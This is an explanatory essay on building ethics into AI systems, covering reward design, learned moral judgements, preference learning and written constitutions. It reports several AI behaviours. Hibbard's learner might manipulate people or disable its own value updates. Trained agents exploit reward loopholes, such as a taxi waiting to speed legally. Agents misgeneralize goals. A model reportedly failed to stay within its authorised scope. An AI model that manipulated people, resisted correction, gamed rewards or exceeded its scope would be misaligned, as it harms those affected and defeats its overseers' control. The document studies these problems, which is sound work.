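A learning system may also interfere with the people it learns from. In 2001 Hibbard proposed that AI systems learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language and treat it as a reward. He later accepted that such a system might alter people to make them express more happiness. His solution is to evaluate future outcomes by the values people hold now. Suppose patients now rate an afternoon alone at 0.2 out of 1, and the robot could talk them into rating it at 0.9. The robot would gain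 by persuading them and then leaving them alone if it used their future ratings, but not if it used their present ones, because the afternoon would still count as 0.2 whatever it said.

Hibbard combines this with regular updates that record people's current values. The combination removes the robot's incentive to change people but not its influence on them. If patients who spend all day with a robot gradually lose interest in visitors, the next update will give visitors a lower value, although nobody intended that. The updates also create a conflict, because the system may calculate that preventing the next one would best serve its present values. Hibbard therefore builds the updates into the agent's definition, so that the agent doesn't choose whether to make them, but he recognises that it might still try to remove them.

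Someone must also decide by hand whose values count as people are born and die. Suppose three people rate their lives at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, for an average of 0.6. If the system drops the dead from the average, it rises to 0.85 when the unhappiest person dies, so a system designed to maximize the average could increase it by killing her. Hibbard therefore keeps the dead in the sum with a value of 0, so that her death lowers the average to about 0.57.

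A hospital could require its ethics committee to approve every change to the robot's table, and could do the same for a trained robot by freezing its network between reviews. This would prevent the son from changing the robot's values and would slow any drift. The committee would still have to judge whether a proposed change was a moral improvement or only the result of successful persuasion, and a committee in the 1950s would probably have left the table unchanged.

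## Hand-set numbers inside a learning system

When a committee approves a robot's table of values, it knows which numbers the robot will add up at each decision. If those numbers are instead used in a reward function, they only shape the much larger set of numbers that the robot learns during training, which no committee has approved.

### How a reward changes behaviour

Q-learning, one of the oldest methods of training by reward, has a short formula. For every situation s and action a, the program stores an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes the action and then chooses as well as it can. After each step it corrects the estimate:

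new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (best Q in the next situation) − old Q(s, a)]

Here, r is the reward for the step. The learning rate, α, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

Suppose the care robot trains with −5 for a missed dose and −3 for an override, starting from estimates of zero, with α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9. The first time it accepts a refusal, its estimate for accepting moves from 0 to −2.5. The second time it moves to −3.75, and with practice it approaches −5. The estimate for overriding approaches −3 in the same way, so far only copying the designer's numbers. But the robot can also leave and ask again after lunch. If most patients then take the pill, so that its best option after lunch averages −1, its estimate for leaving approaches 0.9 × −1 = −0.9. Leaving then has the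 highest of the three estimates, even though the designer didn't set a number for it.

The discount factor also affects the robot's conduct. Suppose every patient refused again after lunch, so that the robot ended up overriding them all. Its estimate for leaving would be 0.9 × −3 = −2.7, which is still better than the −3 for overriding immediately, so it would delay every override without benefiting anyone. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) trained simulated taxis to follow traffic rules. He advises a discount factor of 1 for counting violations when the task is sure to end, so that late violations count in full.

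### What the agent ends up with

In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that people often misread this process. A reward arrives after an act and strengthens whatever in the agent led to it. It doesn't give the agent a goal, so a trained agent won't necessarily pursue reward or what the designer meant the reward to represent. If the simulated patients always got upset when the robot overrode them, the robot might learn to avoid overriding people or to avoid upsetting them, since both habits would have earned the same rewards.

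Turner's point matters little for a program that stores a separate estimate for every situation and keeps practising in all of them, because its estimates converge on the true totals. It matters much more for neural networks, which have to extend what they learned to situations they never practised. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game that rewarded them for reaching a coin, which always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents mostly ran past it to the end. The reward function was correct, and a better choice of number would not have helped.

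An agent can also do exactly what it is rewarded for and still surprise its designer. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, simulated a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about, and some fall into the river and drown unless the robot pulls them out. The robot can also knock somebody off the bridge by walking into them. Dargasz wrote a program to judge the robot's conduct, and its rules required the robot to keep still or stay off the bridge while anybody else was on it. But her reward function penalized only an actual push, so the robot learned to walk onto an occupied bridge and stop short of the other person. The rules also required the robot to rescue people in the order in which they fell in. The reward came only when nobody was left in the water, so the robot started with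 whoever was nearest, which may well be the better policy but was not one that anybody chose.

### Three jobs for a drone

Designers usually find reward numbers by guessing, training the agent, watching what it does and guessing again. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, cite two studies of this practice. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Knox and colleagues noted collision penalties ranging from 10 points to 1,000 in papers on self-driving cars. As with JEREMY's scale, such figures mean little until one knows what else the car earns points for. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth and colleagues had experts write reward functions for a grid of just sixteen squares, which took them four attempts on average. In their subtitle, they also warn of overfitting: a reward tuned to one learning program may fail with another.

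Rigley and colleagues tested whether a designer could take the numbers from a mathematical model that specialists already use instead of guessing them. They compared the two methods on three drone tasks.

| Job | Hand-set reward | Reward from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Drop aid over a disaster area | Points for flying over a hotspot, −1 for other squares | Predicted deaths × people affected × cost of damage |
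| Cross a game reserve | −10 or −50 for scaring animals away | How far the drone pushes predator and prey numbers off their normal course |
| Take a defibrillator to a patient | A penalty for delay or for each square crossed | The patient's expected chance of survival |

For each job, the researchers built five grids of 20 by 20 squares with random starting and finishing points. A programmer wrote five reward functions one after another, setting the numbers by hand and changing them after seeing how the drone behaved. With the model-based reward, there were six reward functions per grid, or 90 runs across the fifteen grids. The drones also earned points for finishing, between 0 and 100 in the hand-set versions and always 50 in the model-based ones.

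In four of the five disaster-area grids, the model-based drone's route covered more total predicted damage than the hand-set drones' routes did on average. It covered more per square in three grids. But the best hand-set drone beat the model-based one in some grids.

The model did best in the game reserve, where its drone caused no disturbance on any grid. The hand-set drones caused significantly more, even though their rewards penalized it. One possible reason is that the reward for finishing could outweigh the penalty for disturbing animals. Suppose the drone would receive 100 points for finishing ten steps from now, and a detour around a herd would add four steps. With the discount factor of 0.9 used here, the 100 points are worth 34.9 by the direct route and 22.9 by the detour. The detour loses 12 points, so a drone with a penalty of 10 flies straight through the herd. With a penalty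 of 50 and only 10 points for finishing, the detour loses 1.2 points and the drone takes it. The programmer found by trial that those numbers worked best. Rigley and colleagues add that the model placed the heavily penalized squares differently from the programmer, so it contributed knowledge about the animals as well as the size of the penalties.

With the defibrillator, the best hand-set reward tied with the model. The model gives the chance of survival after t minutes as

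0.549 × t^(−0.584)

which is 55% after one minute, 37% after two and 14% after ten. The simplest hand-set reward took off 1 point for every square. Since any delay lowers the chance of survival, the fastest route is best on either scale, and the exact shape of the curve makes no difference. It would matter if the drone had to choose between patients. Suppose it could reach one patient in one minute instead of two, or another in seven minutes instead of nine. A flat charge for time favours the second option, which saves two minutes. The model favours the first, which adds 18 percentage points to a patient's chance of survival, while the second adds about 2.

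### What the model left to the programmer

Rigley and colleagues conclude that hand-setting is unreliable and that models give more consistent results. The spread among the hand-set drones supports the first claim, but one programmer wrote all the versions, so the experiment can't show how much programmers differ. The second claim is harder to judge because the main comparison is between a finished model and the average of five drafts, whereas a designer would deploy her best draft. No draft could have beaten the model in the game reserve, but the best one equalled it with the defibrillator and sometimes beat it over the disaster area.

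The measures of success also favoured the model-based drones. Rigley and colleagues scored routes with the same damage formula and survival curve they had used to train those drones. In the reserve, they measured changes in both animal numbers and the modelled balance between species. A drone trained to raise a certain number will usually score well on it, so the hand-set drones' occasional wins are more impressive.

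The points for finishing were still set by hand, and they provided much of the incentive to hurry. The model-based defibrillator drone trained with a discount factor of 0.9, so wasting one step just before the finish would lose it 5 of the 50 points. The survival model can subtract at most 0.549 per step. The 50 points alone would therefore have made the drone hurry over the last part of its route. The hand-set drones in that job trained with a discount factor of 0.6, so the two groups differed in more than their rewards.

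Choosing a model is also a moral decision. The disaster formula multiplies deaths, people affected and cost of damage, and the cost is higher where GDP is higher. For an invented square with 10,000 people and a GDP figure of 10, doubling the GDP raises the score by about 18%, using the published coefficients and leaving out area, which was the same for every square. If two squares have the same population, the drone therefore prioritizes the richer one for aid. A programmer who had to write that priority into a table would probably have noticed it.

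### Calculating a weight

Another way to avoid guessing is to calculate how large an ethical weight has to be. In *Instilling Moral Value Alignment by Means of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues start with one reward for the task and another for ethics, and join them with a weight:

total = task reward + w × ethical reward

Their algorithm finds how large the ethical weight w must be for the ethically best policy to have the highest total. Suppose that ignoring a drowning man scores 0.9 for the task and 0 for ethics, while rescuing him first scores 0.6 and 0.8. Rescuing him has the higher total when 0.6 + 0.8w exceeds 0.9, so w must be greater than 0.375. When there are many policies, w must be large enough for the ethically best one to have a higher total than each of the others.

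Dargasz ran the algorithm on her bridge. It returned a weight of 0.53 for a robot that always sets out from the usual starting point and 3.56 for a robot that might start anywhere. The second weight is higher because that robot might start in a position where it is about to complete its delivery and has to turn back to rescue people. A designer who tuned the weight by watching robots leave the usual starting point might have settled on 1, and would have learned about the other position only when a robot there failed to rescue someone.

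Dargasz then trained a robot with a weight of 3.45, slightly below the larger figure. In 1,000 trials it made every delivery, pushed nobody and rescued people in all 874 trials in which somebody needed it. She compared it with a robot of her own design that works out its duties from rules that rank rescuing people above not pushing them. That robot also made every delivery and rescued people in all 631 trials in which somebody fell in, but it pushed people off the bridge 44 times. It always rushed to the rescue, whereas the weighted robot had learned that it could wait one step for the person on the bridge to move and still arrive in time. The weighted robot had also learned to go to the place where somebody was going to fall in and wait there, which would be of little use on a different riverbank.

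The calculation requires a complete list of situations, which Dargasz had to estimate by random sampling, and a world in which every action has one definite result. It also takes the ethical reward as given. Dargasz chose the penalty for a push and the reward for a rescue by hand, and the weight only ensures that the reward for packages can't outweigh them.

### Penalty, ranking or filter

A designer who doesn't trust a penalty can have the program compare violations before reward, or use a filter that removes forbidden actions before the program chooses. In Alcaraz's example, a self-driving taxi has to collect a customer in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Stopping on the road is illegal because there is a parking space nearby. The last two columns add invented penalties to his figures.

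| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations | Total with a penalty of 30 | Total with a penalty of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 | 70 | 50 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 | 50 | 30 |

The taxi stops on the road when the penalty is 30 and drives to the parking space at the legal limit when it is 50. Alcaraz thinks no fixed penalty is safe when rewards have no upper limit, because a large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. He also considers multiplying the reward by zero after a violation, but a taxi that expected to lose 10 points could then avoid the loss by breaking a rule, and a second violation would add no further penalty.

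Penalties nevertheless did well in simulated dilemmas. In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 98 scenarios based on the trolley problem, with moral rules in a strict order. They turned each order into weights. The lowest rule gets a weight of 1, and each higher rule gets 100 times the sum of 1 and all the weights below it, so three rules get 1, 200 and 20,200. They trained one agent with a penalty based on these weights, two with a cap on their total penalties, and one for the task alone. The agent with the penalty scored highest in all 14 results they compare.

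Some of those scores are less impressive than they look, because a rule with a small weight barely affects them. Suppose the rule against pushing anyone to their death has a weight of 200 and the rule to minimize deaths has a weight of 1. If five people will die when the agent does nothing and three when it pulls a lever, doing nothing scores 0.995 and pulling the lever 0.997. In one scenario, an agent that acted at random scored 0.955, well above both agents with a cap, perhaps because it seldom pushed anybody. In other scenarios the penalty made a large difference. In one of them, the agent with the penalty scored 0.786 and the random agent 0.051. But the score uses the same weights as the penalty, so that agent had trained on much of what the test measured. Rosen and colleagues did not test a filter or an agent that compares the rules in order, so the result favours penalties only over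 caps.

In Alcaraz's example, ranking violations first makes the taxi drive at 50 km/h however much reward it would get for stopping. But under a strict ranking, tiny differences determine the choice, as they did with the painkillers, and in a trained program these may just be estimation errors. Alcaraz therefore adds a tolerance for small differences. Suppose the first action has no expected violations and a reward of 10, the second has 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15, and the third has 1 expected violation and a reward of 20. With a strict ranking the program chooses the first action, and with a tolerance of 0.3 it chooses the second. Somebody still has to choose the tolerance, and when Alcaraz set it to 1, the taxi took a short cut across the pavement.

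The ranking also failed to close a loophole. In Alcaraz's simulation, a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late, and lateness excused speeding. In one version, waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had collected its passenger, so it waited until evening, when it could speed. It earned the highest possible reward with no violations.

Dargasz's ranked rules had trouble with uncertainty. She ran 1,000 trials that began with one person in the water and another on the bridge in the robot's way, and gave each collision a 50% chance of pushing the second person in. When the person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot pushed people in 456 times and completed 761 rescues. At 30%, it pushed people in almost as often (450 times) but completed only 413 rescues. The order of its duties didn't depend on the odds, so it kept knocking people into the river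 even when most rescues failed. Dargasz defends the ranking by saying that whoever taught it to the robot did not know the odds. This is a reasonable defence of the teacher, though a designer who saw these results would still want to change the robot.

A filter blocks forbidden actions however large the reward, but an agent trained without one may fail when it is added. Dargasz built a version of her world with two bridges and put a person who never moves on one of them. She trained a robot without a filter, then switched on one that stopped it from pushing people. The robot had learned to take the bridge where the person stood because it was shorter. It kept trying to step onto that bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 trials. A robot trained with the filter on used the other bridge and made all 1,000 deliveries. The filter was a trained network that estimated how likely each action was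 to push somebody. It blocked any action that scored above 0.8, a threshold Dargasz had set by hand.

Alcaraz describes two more weaknesses of filters. A filter may allow a legal action that makes a violation unavoidable later. And if every available action is illegal, an agent that has learned only about rewards can't tell which violation is least serious. A filter therefore suits a ban that the agent can always obey, such as never overriding a refusal. If duties can conflict, the designer also needs a penalty or a ranking to compare the violations.

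### A separate reward for morality

Once a designer has mixed a penalty into a reward, it can be hard to tell which part of the result is moral. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, argue that a trained agent's behaviour can be classified as moral only if the agent has a distinct moral reward function. They apply this test to a 2019 program by Noothigattu and colleagues that learned to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, even though eating them normally earns points. The program inferred a reward function from games in which the player spared the ghosts, then trained one policy on that function and another on the ordinary points. A separate component switched between the two policies during play.

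The inferred function assigned about −0.97 to eating a ghost, but it also assigned 0.55 to eating all the dots, which is only a way to win. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that this program has no moral reward function, only a blend of game points and moral penalties, so there is no principled basis for calling its behavior moral or immoral. They don't claim such a function is impossible, and they recommend that designers write a separate one.

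Separating the rewards has a practical use, though someone who only wants the ghosts left alone may not care what to call the result. Because Dargasz kept the rewards separate, she could see that her rule-based robot made every delivery but pushed people 44 times. In a single total, the rewards for deliveries could have hidden the pushes.

A separate function can still have terrible contents. In a 2016 thought experiment by David Abel and two colleagues, an agent doesn't know whether ethics requires it to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It earns 1 for baking the cake if that is what ethics requires, and 3 for killing them if that is. The best policy is to ask a companion which act is required and then do it. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that, under this function, killing the three people is morally best whenever the companion says so.

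They also doubt that a single number can represent moral reasons, which come in different kinds and may not simply add up. They prefer later work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that gives each value its own reward function, but object to its fixed ranking of the values because, as Ross held, whether a promise outweighs someone's welfare depends on the situation.

### Dials on a finished network

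A designer can also leave the training alone and set a number afterwards. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, took agents that had learned to score points in text-based games, where harmful choices often pay. They also trained classifiers, programs that estimate whether an action involves something such as killing, stealing or deception, on scenes from other games that people had labelled. The average accuracy was about 89%. While an agent plays, its own preferences and the classifier's go into a formula with a dial, d, that somebody sets between 0 and 1:

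probability of an action = (1 − d) × agent's probability + d × classifier's probability

Suppose the agent would kill a guard with a probability of 80% and the classifier gives that action a probability of 10%. Setting d to 0.5 lowers the agent's probability of killing the guard to 45%, and setting d to 1 lowers it to 10%, so killing becomes less likely but remains possible.

Mujtaba and colleagues tested this on ten games. They steered each agent against one kind of misconduct at a time, so the points below for steered agents are averages over several agents. The killing figures come from the agents steered against killing, and are scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100.

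| Agent | Game points | Killing |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 29.7 | 162 |
| Steered with d = 0.5 | 15.6 | 101 |
| Steered with d = 1 | 11.9 | 50 |
| Trained with a penalty for harmful acts | 27.7 | 102 |

At full strength, steering cut killing to half the random level, but the agents then played no better than chance. At half strength, it reduced killing about as much as a penalty during training did, but lowered scores far more. The advantage of steering is that a designer can adjust its strength without spending several hours per game retraining the agent. She can also reverse its sign, so that the same classifier makes an agent more likely to kill.

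Engineers can also set a number by hand inside a language model, which turns text into long lists of numbers as it runs. They record these lists for a set of honest examples and a set of deceptive ones, average each set, and subtract the deceptive average from the honest one. The result is called a steering direction. The engineers then choose a multiple of it to add while the model runs, which tends to make the output more like the honest examples. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (2, 1) for the honest examples and (0, 3) for the deceptive ones. The direction would be (2, −2), and at half strength the engineers would add 1 to the first number and subtract 1 from the second. In 2023, Turner and colleagues changed the tone of text from an older model, GPT-2 XL, with a direction made from just two words, "Love" and "Hate".

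A person chooses the multiple, as a designer chooses a weight, but the content of the direction comes from the examples. If the honest examples were also the polite ones, the direction will contain some politeness, and raising the multiple may make the model more polite without making it more honest.

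## Learning ethical judgements from human examples

A steering direction built from examples only adjusts a network that has already been trained. Human judgement can shape the training itself in three main ways. Researchers can collect people's verdicts on single cases, ask people to choose between two cases and fit a reward function to their choices, or write principles in ordinary language and train a language model to follow them.

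### 1.7 million verdicts

Delphi learned from people's judgements of individual situations. A user types in a situation, and Delphi answers yes or no, or with a few words such as "it's rude". In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe merging four existing collections of judgements into its training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, had supplied the judgements, and most of these workers were educated white Americans. The team then took a language model that had practised answering common-sense questions and trained it to reproduce the crowdworkers' judgements. The practice helped because judging whether a child should touch an electric socket with a coin requires some grasp of what would happen.

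On 1,000 entries it had not trained on, Delphi's verdicts matched the labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from 2023. Delphi's verdicts also change with context. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with varying amounts of context, and Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's. In 74.5% of cases, the size of the shift matched too. A table of values could reproduce the verdicts on bears, but only if someone had thought to include those situations.

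Much of this ability seems to have come from the underlying language model. Trained on fewer than 2,000 examples, a thousandth of the full set, Delphi matched 86.9% of the labels on a larger test. Training on the full set raised that to 93.2%. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* tests a method that needs no human labels. The method starts with random labels on a few cases, then adds and revises labels until the model can predict each one well from the others and few contradict each other. On about 2,000 entries from the Norm Bank, the resulting labels agreed with the crowdworkers' at least 81% of the time for all four models tested. Three of the models did slightly better after training on these labels than after training on human ones. The models still got their moral content from people, because they had learned from human writing, but nobody had labelled that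 writing as right or wrong.

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, and the public soon found verdicts much worse than the test results suggest. According to the Carnegie Council, Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, though it called $15 billion wasteful. Visitors also got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi struggled to judge illegal acts, such as running a red light in a hurry, which its makers think should never be acceptable.

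These failures are compatible with 92.8% accuracy because the test entries came from the same collections as the training data, whereas many visitors were trying to make Delphi fail. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of the unusual queries that cause errors. Crowdworkers describing everyday life had little reason to write anything like it.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected about 105 of them (1.3%), and about 30 of those concerned thirteen groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the rejections fell to 0.2%. Some of the original rejections may therefore have described the world accurately.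 North Koreans, for example, lack many of these rights in practice. The team then collected judgements on queries that the public version had got wrong and trained an improved model, which rejected 0.7% of the statements in the original wording and 0.1% of those with "should".

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that such a system is unsafe however accurate it becomes. They object that the Norm Bank mixes different kinds of judgement. Delphi calls drinking soy milk "bad" for someone who is allergic to soy, which is sound medical advice but hardly a moral criticism. A care robot with a penalty for "bad" acts would treat the patient's drink as wrongdoing. They also point out that a line of text is a poor substitute for a situation. In the phrase "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", which they take from a 2021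 paper on Delphi, the cheeseburger could be the weapon or something the victim has.

### Choosing between two patients

In preference learning, people compare two options and a program works out scores that would explain their choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that people choose A over B = A's score / (A's score + B's score)

Suppose 100 nurses compare accepting a patient's refusal of a vitamin with overriding it, and 80 prefer accepting it. Scores of 4 for accepting and 1 for overriding fit their answers, as do 8 and 2, since only the ratio matters. Engineers usually take the logarithms of the scores to get rewards, so scores of 4 and 1 become rewards of 1.39 and 0. An agent can then train on those rewards just as it would on numbers a designer made up.

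Observing behaviour gives weaker evidence than asking for comparisons. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no choice could have earned more. Their method starts from a list of named values and separately learns what serves each value and how much weight each person gives it. They tested it on simulated firefighters and on drivers choosing routes through a network modelled on Shanghai's roads. The drivers' weights were hard to learn because the values tended to favour the same routes. If the quickest route is also the cheapest, a driver who takes it hasn't shown whether she cares about time or money.

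The kidney exchange combines learned weights with a handwritten program. Each patient in such an exchange has a willing donor whose kidney is unsuitable for them, and the program looks for sets of patient-donor pairs that can swap kidneys. Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which characteristics should affect who gets a kidney. They kept the three most popular answers: age, health-related behaviour and general health. Age was by far the most popular, but the question had mentioned it as an example. Another 289 people then chose between eight imaginary patients in every possible pairing, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry score to each patient. Four of the eight appear here.

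| Patient | How often people chose this patient | Fitted weight | Evenly spaced weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, no other major illness | 94.0% | 1 | 1 |
| 30, rarely drank, skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 70, rarely drank, no other major illness | 56.1% | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 70, drank heavily, skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 | 0.993 |

These weights measure how often people would choose one patient over another, not how much each patient's life matters. Weights of 1 and 0.236 mean that about 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second, and Freedman and colleagues warn against concluding that saving the first is four times as important. If everyone preferred a patient who was one day younger, the fitted ratio would grow without limit, even if they cared very little about the difference.

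The researchers therefore used the weights only to break ties. The program first finds the largest possible number of transplants and then uses the weights to choose between solutions of that size, so the number of transplants has lexical priority. This rule couldn't have come from the survey, because nobody had asked respondents whether two patients of one kind should outweigh three of another.

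The program matched about 62% of the pairs over five simulated years, with or without the fitted weights. With the weights, it matched the most popular kind of patient nearly twice as often as the least popular. Most of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

Freedman and colleagues then replaced the fitted weights with the evenly spaced ones, in the same order, and the results changed very little. The sizes of the weights could have mattered, because they can reverse a decision. Given a choice between two patients from the second row and a pair with one patient from the top row and one from the bottom, the program picks the top-and-bottom pair under the fitted weights, by 1.003 to 0.472, and the second-row pair under the even ones, by 1.998 to 1.993. Such choices evidently came up too seldom to affect the totals.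 A designer who knew the public's order of priority could therefore have written it by hand and got nearly the same results.

### When people change their answers

Freedman and colleagues asked each person to make each comparison only once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a study in which people compared the same kidney patients more than once. Their answers changed often enough that the researchers warned that an AI tool built on such answers may not match people's values. They also looked at whether people's consistency was related to how long they took, how many features differed between the patients, and how hard they found the choice.

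Bradley–Terry scores don't distinguish inconsistent answers from disagreement between people. If every nurse prefers accepting the refusal but gives the opposite answer a fifth of the time, the ratio of the scores is 4 to 1. The ratio is the same if a fifth of the nurses firmly believe in overriding the refusal. The designer can safely follow the majority answer in the first case, but in the second she is overruling people who disagree, and may owe them a justification.

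People may also change their minds for good reasons. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a study designed to distinguish such changes from random error. Participants compared kidney patients on eight features, including dependent children, past violent crimes and years on the waiting list. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. Someone who answers the same comparison differently within a session is probably unsure or inattentive, but someone who gives one answer twice in the first session and the other answer twice in a later one may have reconsidered. A hospital that simply retrained its program on the latest answers would give both people's answers equal weight, with no way to identify the ones they would stand by.

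### A car that never swerved left

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, compared a reward learned from people with a programmed one, and the programmed one appeared to perform much better. Their program decides whether a self-driving car should keep going, swerve left or swerve right when braking can't prevent a collision. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and kept 40 for testing. A codebook of written rules defined the correct answers. In the utilitarian version, the correct action was the one that hit the fewest pedestrians.

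Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied these moral theories, compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethically appropriate. A Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into a reward. This made up 70% of the program's total reward, and programmed safety rules supplied the rest. The program's agreement with the codebook levelled off near 50% during training, and the program scored 42.5% on the test. When the researchers trained it on the programmed reward alone, agreement peaked at 90.3%.

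Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters favoured inaction and heroic self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the program accurately learned this preference. If so, its low score is partly a result of the marking scheme, because the raters gave their own moral opinions but the program was marked against a utilitarian codebook. A program that had learned the raters' views perfectly would have lost marks wherever they disagreed with the codebook. The programmed reward must have favoured the codebook's answers, since the program trained on it gave them nine times out of ten. The two scores also aren't quite comparable. The 42.5% is 17 correct answers out of 40 at the end of training, while the 90.3% is a peak and doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 40.

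The marking scheme doesn't explain everything, though. The program trained on human feedback never swerved left in the 200 scenarios, although that was the correct answer in half of them and always swerving left would have scored 50%. Raters who disliked active harm should have made swerves in both directions rarer, and it isn't obvious why a preference for self-sacrifice would favour the right-hand side. Self-sacrifice also shouldn't have lost the program many marks, because the codebook counted pedestrians, so a car that wrecked itself to spare them would usually have given the correct answer.

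A one-sided failure like this looks more like the result of a reward model that learned badly from too little data. Mbrice and colleagues partly agree, describing the learned reward as overfitted to noise in the raters' preferences. That description is hard to reconcile with their claim that the program learned those preferences faithfully. They argue that the training system was sound because it also learned a Kantian version of the task. But the correct answer in that version was always to keep going, so a program could score perfectly without using any information about the scenario. The run without human feedback is a better check on the driving program, but it bypassed the reward model, which is where the fault would probably be.

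Biased raters may still have contributed to the result. Two people are too few to show how people in general judge these cases, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge. It would help a great deal to know how often the raters preferred the codebook's action and how well the reward model predicts comparisons it wasn't trained on. If the raters agreed with the codebook in 45% of cases, they weren't utilitarians, whereas 85% agreement would mean that something went wrong between their ratings and the car's behaviour. On the present evidence, a faulty reward model is the most likely reason for the missing left turns, and the programmed reward would have had an advantage even without that fault.

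### Prohibitions written in words

A chatbot answers questions about almost anything, so its makers can't collect comparisons for every kind of case. Some companies write down how they want their chatbots to behave. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its chatbot, Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that the 2023 version was a list of principles from sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The new version is mostly explanations.

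Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* compares firm rules with good judgement in much the same terms as the machine ethicists, and adds that rules are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. The company generally prefers judgement and keeps firm rules for some cases, such as when a mistake would be very serious. It asks Claude to put safety first, then ethics, then the company's specific guidelines, then helpfulness. Lower priorities still count in the overall judgement, so the order isn't lexical. A short list of hard constraints is not subject to this weighing. One is never to give significant help to an attack with biological weapons, and Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) mentions another, against helping to "kill or disempower" humanity.

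The constitution also gives a reason to be cautious about adding rules. Anthropic worries that if it trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when that wouldn't help the person, Claude would learn more broadly to protect itself rather than the person it is talking to. Unlike a new row in the medicine table, which affects only the cases it covers, a new rule in training can change behaviour in unrelated conversations.

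The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains "red-line principles" and a chain of command for conflicting instructions. It assigns every rule and instruction a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. The model should generally write a humorous insult if a user asks for one, because the default rule against abuse ranks below the user's request, but it should not help a user make a bomb, because the rule against that belongs to a small set, mostly prohibitions, that neither users nor developers can override.

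Training has to turn the principles into behaviour, however firmly they are worded. According to Fortune, Anthropic has the model criticise and revise its own responses using the principles. For example, if a draft answer explained how to grow a dangerous bacterium, the model would identify the problem and remove the explanation. Training on many such revisions makes the model more likely to give answers like the revised ones. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, adds that the company uses the document to produce artificial training data and to rank responses. Ranking compares responses, as preference learning does, but here a written text helps decide which one is better.

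Removing an action from a robot's list of options makes the action impossible, whereas training a network against it changes many numbers and usually makes it very unlikely. The difference is hard to see in tests. A model that broke a rule once in every 100,000 relevant requests would have a 99% chance of handling a thousand of them without a mistake. Anthropic acknowledges in the preface to Claude's constitution that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, and promises to report where the behaviour falls short.

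A recent case at OpenAI suggests that the gap matters in practice. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Staying within scope isn't itself a moral principle, but it is a fairly plain instruction compared with being ethical, and one of the world's best-funded developers couldn't get its model to follow it reliably. The test results alone don't show whether the training was poor or the task unusually hard. The safeguard that worked was outside the network, in people's decision not to release the model.

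### Does approval make it right?

Even a system that reproduced human judgements perfectly might be wrong, because the judgements might be wrong. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) object to purely learned ethics on the old philosophical ground that facts about what is the case don't by themselves imply what ought to be. Even if 90% of nurses approve of hiding a diagnosis, it doesn't follow that a robot ought to hide one. Kim and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that correctly learned how some Twitter users talk and was soon posting racist messages of its own.

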